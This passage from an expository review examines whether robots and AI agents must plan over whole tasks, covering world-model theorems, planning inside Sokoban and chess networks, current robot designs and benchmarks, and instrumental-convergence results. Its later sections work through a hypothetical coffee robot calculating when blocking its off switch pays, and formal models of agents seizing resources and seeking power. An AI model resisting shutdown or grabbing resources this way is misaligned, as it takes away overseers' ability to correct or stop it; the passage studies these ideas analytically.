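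Cifuentes points out a strange consequence of his extension to hidden states. Even if all the states looked identical to the agent, it would have to know how the world moves between them to meet the condition. This is because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can reach a goal without noticing. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be perfect without knowing the underlying world. For physical tasks, it makes sense to define goals by the real states, because an owner wants clean plates rather than a camera image that looks like clean plates.

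Cifuentes also narrows the range of goals at which the agent has to be competent, showing that goals with just two alternatives are enough. The original bets count each order of holds and drops as a separate alternative, and a robot can hold a plate exactly 70 times in 100 in about 3 × 10²⁵ orders. An ideal robot with a 70 per cent chance of holding the plate would rather bet on three holds in a row (a chance of 0.343) than on a drop at the first attempt (0.3), but would rather bet on that drop than on four holds in a row (0.240). From these two choices, an observer can work out that the robot holds the plate between 68 and 72 per cent of the time.

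His proof also shows that these goals have little to do with planning. After its first action, the agent can do as well by moving at random as by any other strategy, because it will eventually return to the right state for another attempt and loses nothing by taking a long time. Its only real decision is which side of the bet to take. Cifuentes thinks the result for hidden states might not hold if the agent also had to be quick.

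### A model without a plan

Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they proved only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose an enormous table listed the best action for every possible situation and goal. An observer could recover the world's probabilities from the table by testing it with the same bets, but a machine using the table would only look up entries, with a planning horizon of zero.

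No real machine could store such a table, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. A capable agent presumably has to compute many of its answers, as Gillen and Barnett argued, but that conclusion rests on limits on storage rather than on the theorem. There is more than one way to compute an answer. The tutorial *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes a policy, which predicts the action to take in a given context, from a forward model, which predicts what an action will lead to. An effective policy often captures something about how the world changes, but it may never predict the next state.

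A specialist robot may also fall outside the theorem. A bricklaying machine accepts one sort of goal, and its makers have no reason to train it to bet on how many bricks it will drop. A machine able to build in any weather, with any materials and on any ground would plausibly be competent at so many goals that it must have a good model, but much physical skill is narrower than that.

Physical work also breaks the assumption that every state can be reached from every other. A shattered plate stays shattered, and cured concrete does not become liquid again. For the same reason, the theorem does not cover a robot that someone switches off permanently, and most arguments about instrumental goals centre on that event.

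The theorem does not support the idea that an agent will acquire wider ends. The agent is given each goal from outside and would pursue the opposite goal equally well, much like Christiano's planner that works for whoever asks. Richens and colleagues think the result could be useful for safety, since overseers could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. An accurate model would also help an agent find wider means if it looked for them.

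### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Researchers can examine a trained network's internal activity to investigate whether it looks ahead. Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and others at DeepMind trained networks to play Sokoban by *model-free* reinforcement learning, meaning they supplied neither a world model nor a search procedure. The networks played as if they planned, and did better with extra time to compute. But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design and examined its internals. They counted it as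 planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and acted on them.

Bush and colleagues first used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activity. The network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of an eight-by-eight board. The probes used the 32 numbers for one square to predict from which direction the player would next step onto that square, if at all, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. They did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, most of the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets, though some routes had gaps.

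A network might represent its future moves without using that information to choose them. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. The network normally took the short one. They then changed its activity in the middle of play, adding the pattern for "never" on squares along the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network went on to solve the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels in which the player had two routes and 200 in which a box had two routes, and compared the results with adding random patterns of similar strength:

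| Layer changed | Player's route: probe patterns | Player's route: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates for random patterns varied widely, but on average they were far lower than those for the probe patterns, especially in the third layer. This is good evidence that the network acts on what the probes read. Changing part of its plan can make it carry out the new one.

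Bush and colleagues also made the network stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over these rounds, as expected if the network was still working out what to do. They also examined copies of the network saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose activity contained clearer plans also solved more additional levels when given extra time to compute.

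The network seems to plan by a form of search. It extended routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, working on several at once. In some levels, it began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. It also formed plans on boards with more boxes than it had seen in training, and changed its plans when the researchers made walls appear or disappear. Like the rat with a world model, it could respond to a change in the layout without first learning a new series of moves. The evidence that it evaluates routes comes mostly from examples like these, so it is weaker than the evidence from the interventions.

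Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) have since worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes sets of numbers, called path channels, that each represent one direction. A high value at a square means that a box there will go in that direction. The connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a learned world model. These connections extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The values at a wall are negative, and the same connections carry them back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that another route can replace it. This process, which programmers call backtracking, developed here through training on reward alone.

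In an earlier study of such a network, Taufeeque and others found that it sometimes walked in circles at the start of a hard level. It did this less when they gave it thinking time, which suggests that circling gave it more time to compute. This is a very simple case of the strategy that Kokotajlo and his co-author described, in which an agent takes a step only to improve its later planning. The circling was harmless and stayed well within the task.

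The Sokoban results are the best support so far for a link between success at long tasks and planning. These networks learned to plan without being told to, because players who don't plan do badly at the puzzle. Their plans can also extend to the end of the level, and so cover the whole task. But researchers chose Sokoban because it is hard to play without looking ahead. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in one other game and one other type of network, but say it is still unknown whether this holds for agents and environments in general.

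The parts of the plans that researchers have deciphered deal only with the game, as the plans of ordinary chess programs do. They cover boxes, walls, targets and the player's position.

### Chess with and without search

Conventional chess programs examine millions of possible continuations before each move. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and others at Google DeepMind trained a network to play without examining any. They took positions from 10 million games, used Stockfish, which does search, to rate the available moves, and trained the network to predict these ratings. During play, the network rated each legal move and chose the one it rated highest. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, around grandmaster level, though its rating against other programs was considerably lower.

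This looks like evidence that an agent can do well at a long task through reactive control if Stockfish has supplied the foresight earlier. But the network had a weakness that is particularly relevant to long tasks. When it was winning easily, many moves had almost the same rating, and because it judged each position afresh, it could drift between them without ever finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

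A network may still look ahead internally when there is no search program around it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and others studied the network of another program, Leela Chess Zero, without the search that usually accompanies it. In positions where one line of play was clearly best, a simple probe could read the network's own best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. The squares involved in that later move also had an unusually large effect on the network's current move. Bush and colleagues describe this as evidence of lookahead, but say it does not address a wider ability to plan.

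Later work extended both results. Diogo Cruz found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though how far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a language model on board games and found that it played better when it could search, either with a separate program or by writing out possible continuations itself. Learned judgement can therefore replace a lot of explicit search in chess, but the network may be doing some lookahead internally, and additional lookahead still improves play.

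### Sokoban with a body

In Sokoban and chess, the network only has to choose a move, and the program carries it out. *Physically Embedded Planning Problems* (Mirza, Jaegle and colleagues, 2020) has the agent carry out the moves as well. In its simulated version of Sokoban, the agent sees the maze through cameras and controls a ball that rolls into boxes to push them across the floor. It has 45 seconds, divided into 900 control steps, to finish a level. In the paper's versions of tic-tac-toe and Go, the agent plays by touching the board with a robotic arm.

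Model-free agents had already solved more than 90 per cent of the hardest levels of ordinary Sokoban. A model-free agent with the ball solved only about half of the largest mazes, even though its training started with easy ones. It had learned to push boxes onto targets, and the individual movements were not especially difficult. Mirza and colleagues concluded that it had not got beyond greedy play, which is enough for simple levels. Agents that were also given a description of the board and suggested next moves during training solved about 90 per cent.

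The results for the board games were similar. In tic-tac-toe, the model-free agent needed about a million games to play convincingly, while an agent with advice from a perfect player needed about a fifth as many. In Go on a small seven-by-seven board, the model-free agent won about one game in a thousand and never improved, while the advised agent was winning about 60 per cent after four million games. These results are from 2020 and are better evidence about the training methods of that time than about what a robot could learn now.

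They are still a useful test of whether an agent that learns manual skill also learns to plan. The agent with the ball learned to push boxes well without learning to plan the whole level, as Brooks's view would predict. This suggests that pushing well does not require such planning. But the agent failed at the levels where pushing was not enough, as Soares and Yudkowsky would predict.

Having a physical body sometimes made planning less necessary. In ordinary Sokoban, a box in a corner is stuck for good, but the simulated ball could use friction against the box's side to drag it away from the wall. It could also push two boxes at once and squeeze between boxes diagonally. The rules of Sokoban allow none of these moves. When Mirza and colleagues put pegs in the floor to prevent most of them, the levels became much harder. The puzzles were the same, but mistakes were harder to undo, and the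 unaided agent solved only a small fraction of the levels.

This suggests that the planning claim is roughly right for tasks where early mistakes are hard to undo and the layout changes too much to memorize one solution. Pouring foundations is more like Sokoban with the pegs than much kitchen work is, which is closer to the version without them. Even for foundations, neither the theorem nor the networks show whether the machine itself has to look ahead.

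## How present robots carry out long tasks

Current robots offer more direct evidence than theorems or puzzles because their makers usually publish how many movements the controller chooses at a time and what, if anything, it predicts before choosing them. The best-documented household robots choose about a second of movement at a time, but some complete tasks that take fifteen minutes.

*Rationally Engineering Rational Robots* (Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2025) defines a task's horizon as the number of future actions a robot must consider to choose its current one. A job with thousands of actions has a short horizon if the state of the room makes each next action obvious. This horizon is a property of the task, unlike an agent's planning horizon. In these terms, the planning claim is that hard physical tasks have long horizons.

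### Movement in short bursts

The simplest design is a single *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Developers usually start with a network trained on text and images from the internet and train it further on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that can fold laundry, make espresso and peel vegetables. The model came out in April 2026, and in October it was still the newest named model on the company's list of releases.

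π0.7 works in a short cycle:

1. It receives images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints, a few seconds of earlier images and a written prompt.
2. It generates 50 motor commands, which is one second of movement for most of the company's robots.
3. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model generates a new set from fresh images.

Most of the robots therefore commit to no more than half a second of movement at a time. If a robot misses a grasp, the next images show the object still on the table, so it reaches again. As with Herbert, the state of the room largely determines what the robot does next.

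The prompt contains the goal, but training can also determine part of it. In one test, Ai and colleagues told robots to put dishes in the rubbish bin and rubbish in the tub for dishes, the reverse of what they had done in training. Earlier models tended to ignore the instruction and sort as they had in training, while π0.7 followed it much more often. This is a small physical example of Christiano's distinction between a target that people supply and one that they cannot choose, though a habit of sorting dishes is a goal only in a weak sense.

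π0.7 can also work with a separate image generator, which its makers call a lightweight world model. The generator draws what the cameras should see once the robot has finished its current step, and draws it again when the step changes or after four seconds. This helps the robot with unfamiliar instructions. The generator does predict something, but it draws one wanted future and doesn't compare the results of different actions.

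Robots can be quite skilled even with such short horizons. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of large, heavy arms, although all its folding data came from smaller robots. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten experienced operators folding shirts with those arms by remote control for the first time.

Long tasks that are new to π0.7 are harder for it. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when someone simply asked it to, because the job has several stages and takes up to five minutes. It succeeded when a person talked it through each stage, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used these instructions to train a second model, which learned the order of steps the person had worked out and directed π0.7 about as well as the person had.

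### A second model that names the next step

Many developers now divide the work this way from the start. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) gave an earlier Physical Intelligence model a high-level policy that keeps written notes on what the robot has done. This policy reads the task, the notes and the current images, then names the next subtask, such as picking up a bowl, and updates the notes. A low-level policy carries out the subtask in short bursts, using images from the last few seconds.

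The owner's written instruction states the goal, and the notes record the robot's progress towards it. The notes can cover the previous fifteen minutes, but the high-level policy outputs only one subtask at a time, with no written forecast of later ones. It may represent later steps internally, as the Sokoban networks did, though Torne and colleagues did not test for this.

Researchers tested the system on two long jobs. In one, the robot fetched the ingredients and pans for a recipe from cupboards, drawers and the fridge, in kitchens it had never seen. In the other, it put food away, wiped the worktops and washed dishes with soap and running water. The same model without memory did much worse, with each system given ten attempts at each recipe or task. Removing only the recent images could leave the robot washing one plate indefinitely, and removing only the notes made it lose track of steps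 in the recipe or forget to close doors.

When the low-level policy fails, the high-level policy gives it the same subtask again and leaves the notes unchanged until the subtask succeeds. Keeping failed attempts out of the notes helped the robot keep trying. A version that listed every past instruction did significantly worse. People rarely fail in the recordings used for training, so a list with "pick up bowl" three times in a row was unlike anything the model had learned from.

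Sometimes a robot has to try something different. Some fridge doors look as if they could open from either side, and a robot that cannot remember its last attempt may keep pulling on the wrong one. Torne and colleagues trained their model on recordings that included both the failed attempt and a person's correction, and it learned to change its approach after the first one failed. This counts as getting around an obstacle in Soares's sense, but people had demonstrated how to do it beforehand.

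Other designs from 2026 leave more of the long task to the upper model. In *2AM* (2026), a general AI agent holds all the memory of the task and directs a movement model that remembers nothing between instructions. The agent can mark on the camera image which object to grasp or where to put it, and it looks again after each short burst of movement. *WorldScape Policy 2.0* (2026) describes another system, LoHo-Manip, which keeps a list of the subtasks it has done and those that remain. This list is a plan for the rest of the task, though the robot revises it as it goes.

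Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, has the same division. One model reasons about the task, can search the web, and passes instructions to a VLA, which can also generate a short piece of reasoning in text before it moves the robot. A robot sorting rubbish can therefore look up the local recycling rules before it starts. If any part of such a robot has learned what an off switch is for, it is probably the reasoning model, which was trained on text about a wide range of subjects. Researchers have tested how a language model controlling a robot dog reacts to shutdown, and the result is much more relevant to the reasoning model than to the VLA.

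### Searching through predicted outcomes

Robots of the third design do consequentialist planning in the strict sense, comparing the predicted results of several possible actions.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Mido Assran and others described in 2025, first learned from more than a million hours of video to predict missing parts of a scene, as an abstract summary rather than pixel by pixel. The researchers then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how a movement of the arm would change that summary. The user supplies the goal as a photograph. The program samples hundreds of possible movements, predicts the result of each, and samples again around the best ones. It carries out the best movement it finds, then plans again from the resulting scene, even if the movement failed.

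In tests with real arms, V-JEPA 2 planned only one movement ahead and took about 16 seconds to choose each movement. It needed two extra photographs to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, one showing the object in the gripper and one showing it near its destination. It then succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts with a cup and 65 per cent with a box. V-JEPA 2 does plan, but its horizon is no longer than that of π0.7, and people supplied the longer plan as a series of pictures.

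Symbolic planners can plan much further ahead because they leave out most of the detail. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot that represents the world as a set of facts, such as whether a jug is under the tap. The robot learns rules about processes that continue without it, such as water filling the jug, and how long each one takes. The goal is a set of facts that must become true. A search program tries sequences of actions in this model, including waiting, and jumps from one change in the facts to the next without simulating the time between.

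The robot starts with one or two demonstrations and skills such as picking up, placing and pouring. If a plan fails in training, it revises its rules. In one example, its first plan spilled water, so it learned a rule about spills and then made a plan that worked. Liang and colleagues tested it on 50 new tasks in each of five simulated settings, with more objects and more complex goals than in training. It solved nearly all of them in three settings and more than 80 per cent in the other two. Some of the remaining failures occurred because its model included the rule that water spills when nothing is under the tap, but not that it spills when the jug is already full.

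One setting bears on the widening claim. The robot has to topple certain dominoes by pushing others, but some of the targets are too heavy to fall. The planner usually reported correctly that the goal was impossible in those cases. Its model contained only dominoes and pushes, so it had no other means to consider once the search had ruled these out. A planner with a broader model might have found another way to topple the heavy dominoes.

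Language models could supply that breadth. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, used one to predict what a robot's actions would do to blocks on a table. Restricting the search to actions likely to work in the present situation earned higher rewards than having the language model predict the effect of every action. They also proved a result related to the world-model theorem, showing that an agent able to carry out a range of short instructions must contain at least a partial world model. Planning with a partial model requires less computation but leaves out many of the unusual means that a full search could consider.

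### Self-driving cars

A self-driving taxi can work all day while planning only a few seconds ahead, apart from its route. EMMA, a research model that Jyh-Jing Hwang and others at Waymo described in 2024, does the same kind of job as the software that drives Waymo's taxis, though it is not that software. It takes in camera images, the car's recent movement and a simple navigation command, such as to turn left. It then predicts the car's path over the next three seconds in one set of tests and eight in another. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 110 metres in eight seconds, and a half-hour journey lasts 225 times as long.

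The navigation system plans to the end of the journey, but it needs only information about roads and traffic. If the car misses a turn, the system calculates a new route. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez use driving as an example of a task that divides neatly into planning the route, which has a long horizon, and getting to the next junction, which has a short one.

The short horizon must cover the time the car needs to avoid something irreversible. A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour takes about five seconds to stop if it brakes at six metres per second squared. A driver who looks only two seconds ahead will sometimes see a crash coming too late to prevent it, however short the journey. Looking an hour ahead would add almost nothing to safety, because the traffic will have changed by then.

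### Correcting errors on the spot

Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. Suppose a task has 200 steps, the robot gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and any error ruins the task. Its chance of finishing is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

Now suppose the robot notices and corrects nine errors in ten before going on. Only one step in a thousand then ruins the task, and the chance of finishing is

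0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Correction also makes much longer tasks possible. A robot that corrects its mistakes can take about 690 steps before its chance of finishing falls to one half, compared with about 69 for a robot that doesn't. It does this without looking any further ahead, since it only has to see that the plate is still in the sink and reach for it again.

This arithmetic resembles Soares's argument about setbacks, and he could fairly say that the second robot wants clean plates more than the first. But local correction accounts for much of the success that people attribute to long planning. Developers can also reduce errors through training. In *π∗0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence trained a model on its own attempts as well as on human recordings, which roughly halved its failure rate, and then ran it for hours at a time on jobs such as folding laundry and making espresso. People still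 correct some errors. According to a Physical Intelligence post, a company that folds customers' laundry with these models counts how often its remote specialists have to intervene.

The calculation assumes that the robot can see an error and undo it, which is not always possible:

- **Irreversible steps.** If half of the 200 steps cannot be undone, the chance of finishing falls from 82 to about 33 per cent. A robot cannot put a broken egg back together, so it must either make fewer errors at such steps or foresee them.
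- **Hidden state.** A robot cannot tell from a closed drawer whether the scissors are inside. In one of Torne and colleagues' tests, a person hid an object in one of four drawers, and a model without memory found it about a quarter of the time, as expected from guessing. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes the same point about tasks with many stages, where a single image often doesn't show which stage the robot has reached.
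- **Ordering constraints.** A robot that puts a box of sugar down in front of the pantry has to move it again before it can open the door. In this example, from Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, looking a few actions ahead would avoid the problem.

Only some of these cases require planning over the whole task. Memory is often enough for hidden state, because what the robot needs to know has already happened. Doing steps in the wrong order usually wastes time, and the robot can learn a familiar order, such as soap before rinsing, from recordings. The difficult case is a task that needs a new order and includes a step no one can reverse. For example, builders who pour a concrete floor before laying the pipes under it cannot fix the mistake by looking again.

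Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez think that handling objects tends to require planning fairly far ahead, because objects get in each other's way and their weight and shape affect the plan. Like Gillen and Barnett, they think general-purpose machines will need to plan while they work, but their examples, a crowded pantry and a load that needs a wheelbarrow, call for plans that cover perhaps several minutes.

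### How well they perform

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared progress across nine benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, usually measured by how long the task takes a person. In tests of software and reasoning, horizons were doubling every few months. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system was doubling well under once a year, though that estimate relied on reports from owners. The comparison also included simulated manipulation, but only short tasks such as opening a drawer, which provide little evidence about work that takes an hour.

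METR's time horizon is the length of task that a system completes half the time. If a self-driving car needs human help at random, once every ten hours on average, it will complete about half of its seven-hour drives without help. Its time horizon is therefore about seven hours, even if it never predicts more than eight seconds ahead. An increase in this measure shows that systems can do longer tasks, but not that they plan further ahead.

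Household robots are far less reliable than cars. The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, organised by researchers at Stanford University, set 50 chores in a realistic simulation and provided 10,000 human demonstrations averaging about seven minutes each. The winning team, Ilia Larchenko, Gleb Zarin and Akash Karnatak, scored 26 per cent, even with partial credit for unfinished chores. Their system moved the robot in short bursts. It combined an adapted version of an earlier Physical Intelligence VLA with a component that tracks which stage of the chore the robot has reached and some hand-written rules for local corrections.

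Butter-Bench, which Andon Labs published in 2025, tests the part of a robot system that plans, not the part that controls movement. A language model directs a robot vacuum cleaner around an office by choosing simple actions, such as driving to a point or taking a picture. The tasks lead up to delivering butter to someone who asked for it. People using the same controls averaged 95 per cent. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40 per cent, and a version of Gemini built for robots did worse. The vacuum cleaner handled its own steering, so clumsy movement does not explain the gap. The models struggled with routes of several stages and with tasks involving people, such as waiting until someone had taken the butter. The models tested all date from 2025, and later ones may do much better.

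*KinDER*, a benchmark by Huang, Li and colleagues from the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, provides the most direct comparison of planning with learned responses. It tests 13 methods in eight simulated settings, with 250 attempts per method in each. The table gives success rates for a planner that searches with a symbolic model, a VLA further trained on 100 demonstrations per setting, and a *diffusion policy*, a smaller network trained only on those demonstrations.

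| Task | Planner | VLA | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a target area (2D) | 100% | 79% | 88% |
| Press a button, sometimes with a stick | 99% | 53% | 10% |
| Put an object where an obstacle may be in the way | 8% | 50% | 33% |
| Pull an object out from among obstacles with a hook | 1% | 43% | 0% |
| Drive to a target area (3D) | 100% | 25% | 32% |
| Move a box and two objects onto a table | 46% | 0% | 0% |
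| Fit an object into a crowded shelf | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| Open a drawer and sweep five objects into it | 3% | 0% | 14% |
| Average | 57% | 32% | 24% |

The planner did best on average, and only methods with ready-made skills moved the box and objects onto the table. But the planner had an advantage, because people had written those skills and the facts it reasons about, while the VLA and the diffusion policy had to produce every movement themselves. The VLA did much better at pushing and pulling things through clutter, where contact is hard to describe in symbols. Planners that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same ready-made skills averaged 43 per cent with examples to follow and 34 per cent without.

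Planning also depends heavily on the quality of the model. One method used the simulator itself as the model for its search, so its predictions were exact, and it averaged 32 per cent. The same search averaged 8 per cent with a model learned from demonstrations.

In these results, explicit planners have no general advantage on longer tasks. The diffusion policy did best at the drawer task, which has the most stages, though it opened the drawer in 87 per cent of attempts and swept everything into it in only 14 per cent. When Huang and colleagues gave the planner more buttons to press, its success rate fell from 99 per cent with one button to 26 per cent with three, 2 per cent with five and zero with ten. Liang and colleagues' planner handled extra objects better, but in settings where it could learn compact rules. The number of possible combinations, which Gillen and Barnett raised as an objection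 to stored responses, is therefore a problem for planners too.

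## When a limited task gives reason to seek wider means

A robot could have a reason to interfere with its off switch, and with the people who might press it, if its model of the world includes them. The domino planner's model in *ExoPredicator* does not. Russell's coffee-fetching robot is a convenient example for working out how strong the reason to interfere is.

### The coffee robot in numbers

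Suppose that the robot completes its task 90 per cent of the time if nobody interrupts it, and that there is a 1 per cent chance each hour that someone will switch it off. It can prevent this by blocking the switch, but the extra work lowers its chance of success to 88 per cent. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of completing a task that takes *t* hours is

0.9 × 0.99ᵗ.

This falls to 0.88 when *t* is about 2.2. A robot whose only goal is success will therefore leave the switch alone on shorter tasks and block it on longer ones.

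| Task length | Success if it leaves the switch alone | Change from blocking the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89.1% | −1.1 points |
| 2 hours | 88.2% | −0.2 points |
| 8 hours | 83.0% | +5.0 points |
| 24 hours | 70.7% | +17.3 points |
| 1 week | 16.6% | +71.4 points |

Fetching a coffee takes minutes, so on these figures the robot would not block its switch. If blocking the switch took no effort, the robot would block it even for a ten-minute errand.

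A longer task gives the robot more to gain from interfering, but whether it interferes depends on its objective. Suppose the objective also subtracts 0.10 for interference, on a scale where a completed task is worth 1. Blocking the switch is then worth 0.78, and the threshold moves to about 14 hours. A penalty of 0.50 moves it to about 86 hours. If the objective rules out interference, the robot leaves the switch alone however long the task is.

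In this example, a penalty of 0.88 or more works as well as a ban, because blocking the switch is then never worth more than failing the task. This holds only for tasks that end. A machine rewarded for every coffee it ever delivers could gain more by staying on than any fixed penalty would take away, so a penalty that is ample for housework may be far too small for a machine that runs a port.

The robot also has to foresee the interruption. If it predicts only an hour ahead, it sees a 1 per cent risk of being switched off even at the start of a week's work, so blocking the switch isn't worth the effort. Its reason to interfere also weakens as it gets closer to finishing. With two hours left in an eight-hour job, it would do better to leave the switch alone.

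In all these cases the robot's only goal is to get the coffee, so blocking the switch is a wider means to that goal. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, describes such means using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which certain conditions become necessary once someone has imposed an end. Staying switched on is necessary only until the coffee arrives.

### Resources from a place the agent does not care about

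Omohundro and Bostrom made the broader claim that agents with almost any goal would gather resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves a version of this claim in a simple mathematical world made up of separate regions. At every step the agent acts in each region, and the resources it assigns to a region limit what it can do there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent values only the final state of the world, adding up a separate value for each region, and it always finds the best strategy.

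Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, meaning that nothing that happens there affects its total. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in a region that replaces any resources it uses and produces extra ones, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than was used to make them. If a cheap lunch in the indifferent region would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without outside help, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region.

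Another theorem shows that an agent that cares somewhat about the region will still take the resources if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in the region. The agent in the coffee example weighs the 0.10 loss against its gain in the same way.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universce in which each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, which leaves that bit permanently disordered, or spend a unit of energy to turn a zero into a one. If there are enough zeros to change elsewhere, the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it cares about, it burns nearly every zero or turns it into a one. Either could harm people living there. In this model, a powerful agent trades with them only while trade gains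 it more than force would.

The result depends on three assumptions that fit many physical tasks badly:

- The agent has no deadline and does not discount the future, so it can wait a century for a cheap lunch to pay off. A robot that must finish by dinner can't.
- The agent values only the final state. An engineer who wants to finish a bridge without lying to the inspector cannot exist in this model, unless the final state includes a record of the lie.
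- Extra resources must lead to a better result. If a robot can lay the table perfectly with the cutlery in the kitchen, it gains nothing by taking the neighbours', and the theorem does not say that it will.

Unlike Bostrom's agent tasked with making 32 paperclips, the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model always knows exactly what its actions will do, so a limited goal need not give it reason to seek wider means. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that no practical algorithm could find the best strategy in a realistic world.

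The theorem is entirely about wider means. The agent's values are fixed from the start, and its only reason to act in the region it doesn't care about is to get resources for use elsewhere.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Alex Turner, who later proposed the bet about novels to Soares, led a project on which actions are best for most goals, reported in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). As in the theorem about world models, the world has a finite number of states, and fixed probabilities determine how each action changes it. A *reward function* gives every state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, which earns the largest possible total discounted reward.

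The *discount rate*, *γ*, determines how much future rewards count. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by *γ*ᵗ. If each step takes an hour and *γ* is 0.99, a reward 69 hours away counts half as much as one now.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

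Here *V*\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and E means the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already in *s* and cannot change that reward. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can move freely between two states can stay in the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

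Turner and colleagues define "most" goals by rearranging which states carry which rewards. In one of their examples, based on the video game Pac-Man, the player can go left and die at once or go right and survive. If surviving lets the player choose either a cherry or an apple, and the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six ways to assign the values. Death is worth 10 in two of them and a fruit is worth 10 in the other four, so most rearrangements favour going right.

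The theorems generalise this counting argument. If one action offers a copy of every option that another offers, and perhaps more, then at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. An agent that is switched off usually has only one option, which is to stay off.

The results depend heavily on the discount rate, *γ*. Some of the theorems hold at every discount rate, but they require the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, including the timing of each step, and few environments meet that condition. The theorem about shutdown applies to many more environments, but only when *γ* is 1, meaning that the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. When *γ* is 0, only the next state matters, so if rewards are random, an agent choosing between two directions is equally likely to prefer either, whatever lies beyond them.

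Real tasks fall between these extremes. Turner and colleagues show that power changes smoothly as *γ* approaches 1, but they leave the corresponding result about which actions are optimal to future work. Their result on shutdown therefore concerns agents with an unlimited horizon, whereas a kitchen robot with an hour's work has a very short one.

The tendency to keep options open isn't always harmful. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Under most reward functions, the robot does best not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it leaves fewer possible futures. An optimal agent may also pass up power. In one small environment, the agent can move to a place with more options, but under most reward functions that move is a detour.

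The definition of "most" gives every rearrangement equal weight. If an owner rewards a robot for clean plates in the cupboard, one rearrangement gives the same reward for clean plates on the roof, although nobody would use that reward to train a robot. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but add that rewards that do not encourage dangerous power-seeking may be hard to find. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

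Under each reward function, staying on is a wider means to the agent's final goal. The theorem covers many different final goals, but it doesn't show that an agent will acquire a new one.

### Agents that are not optimal

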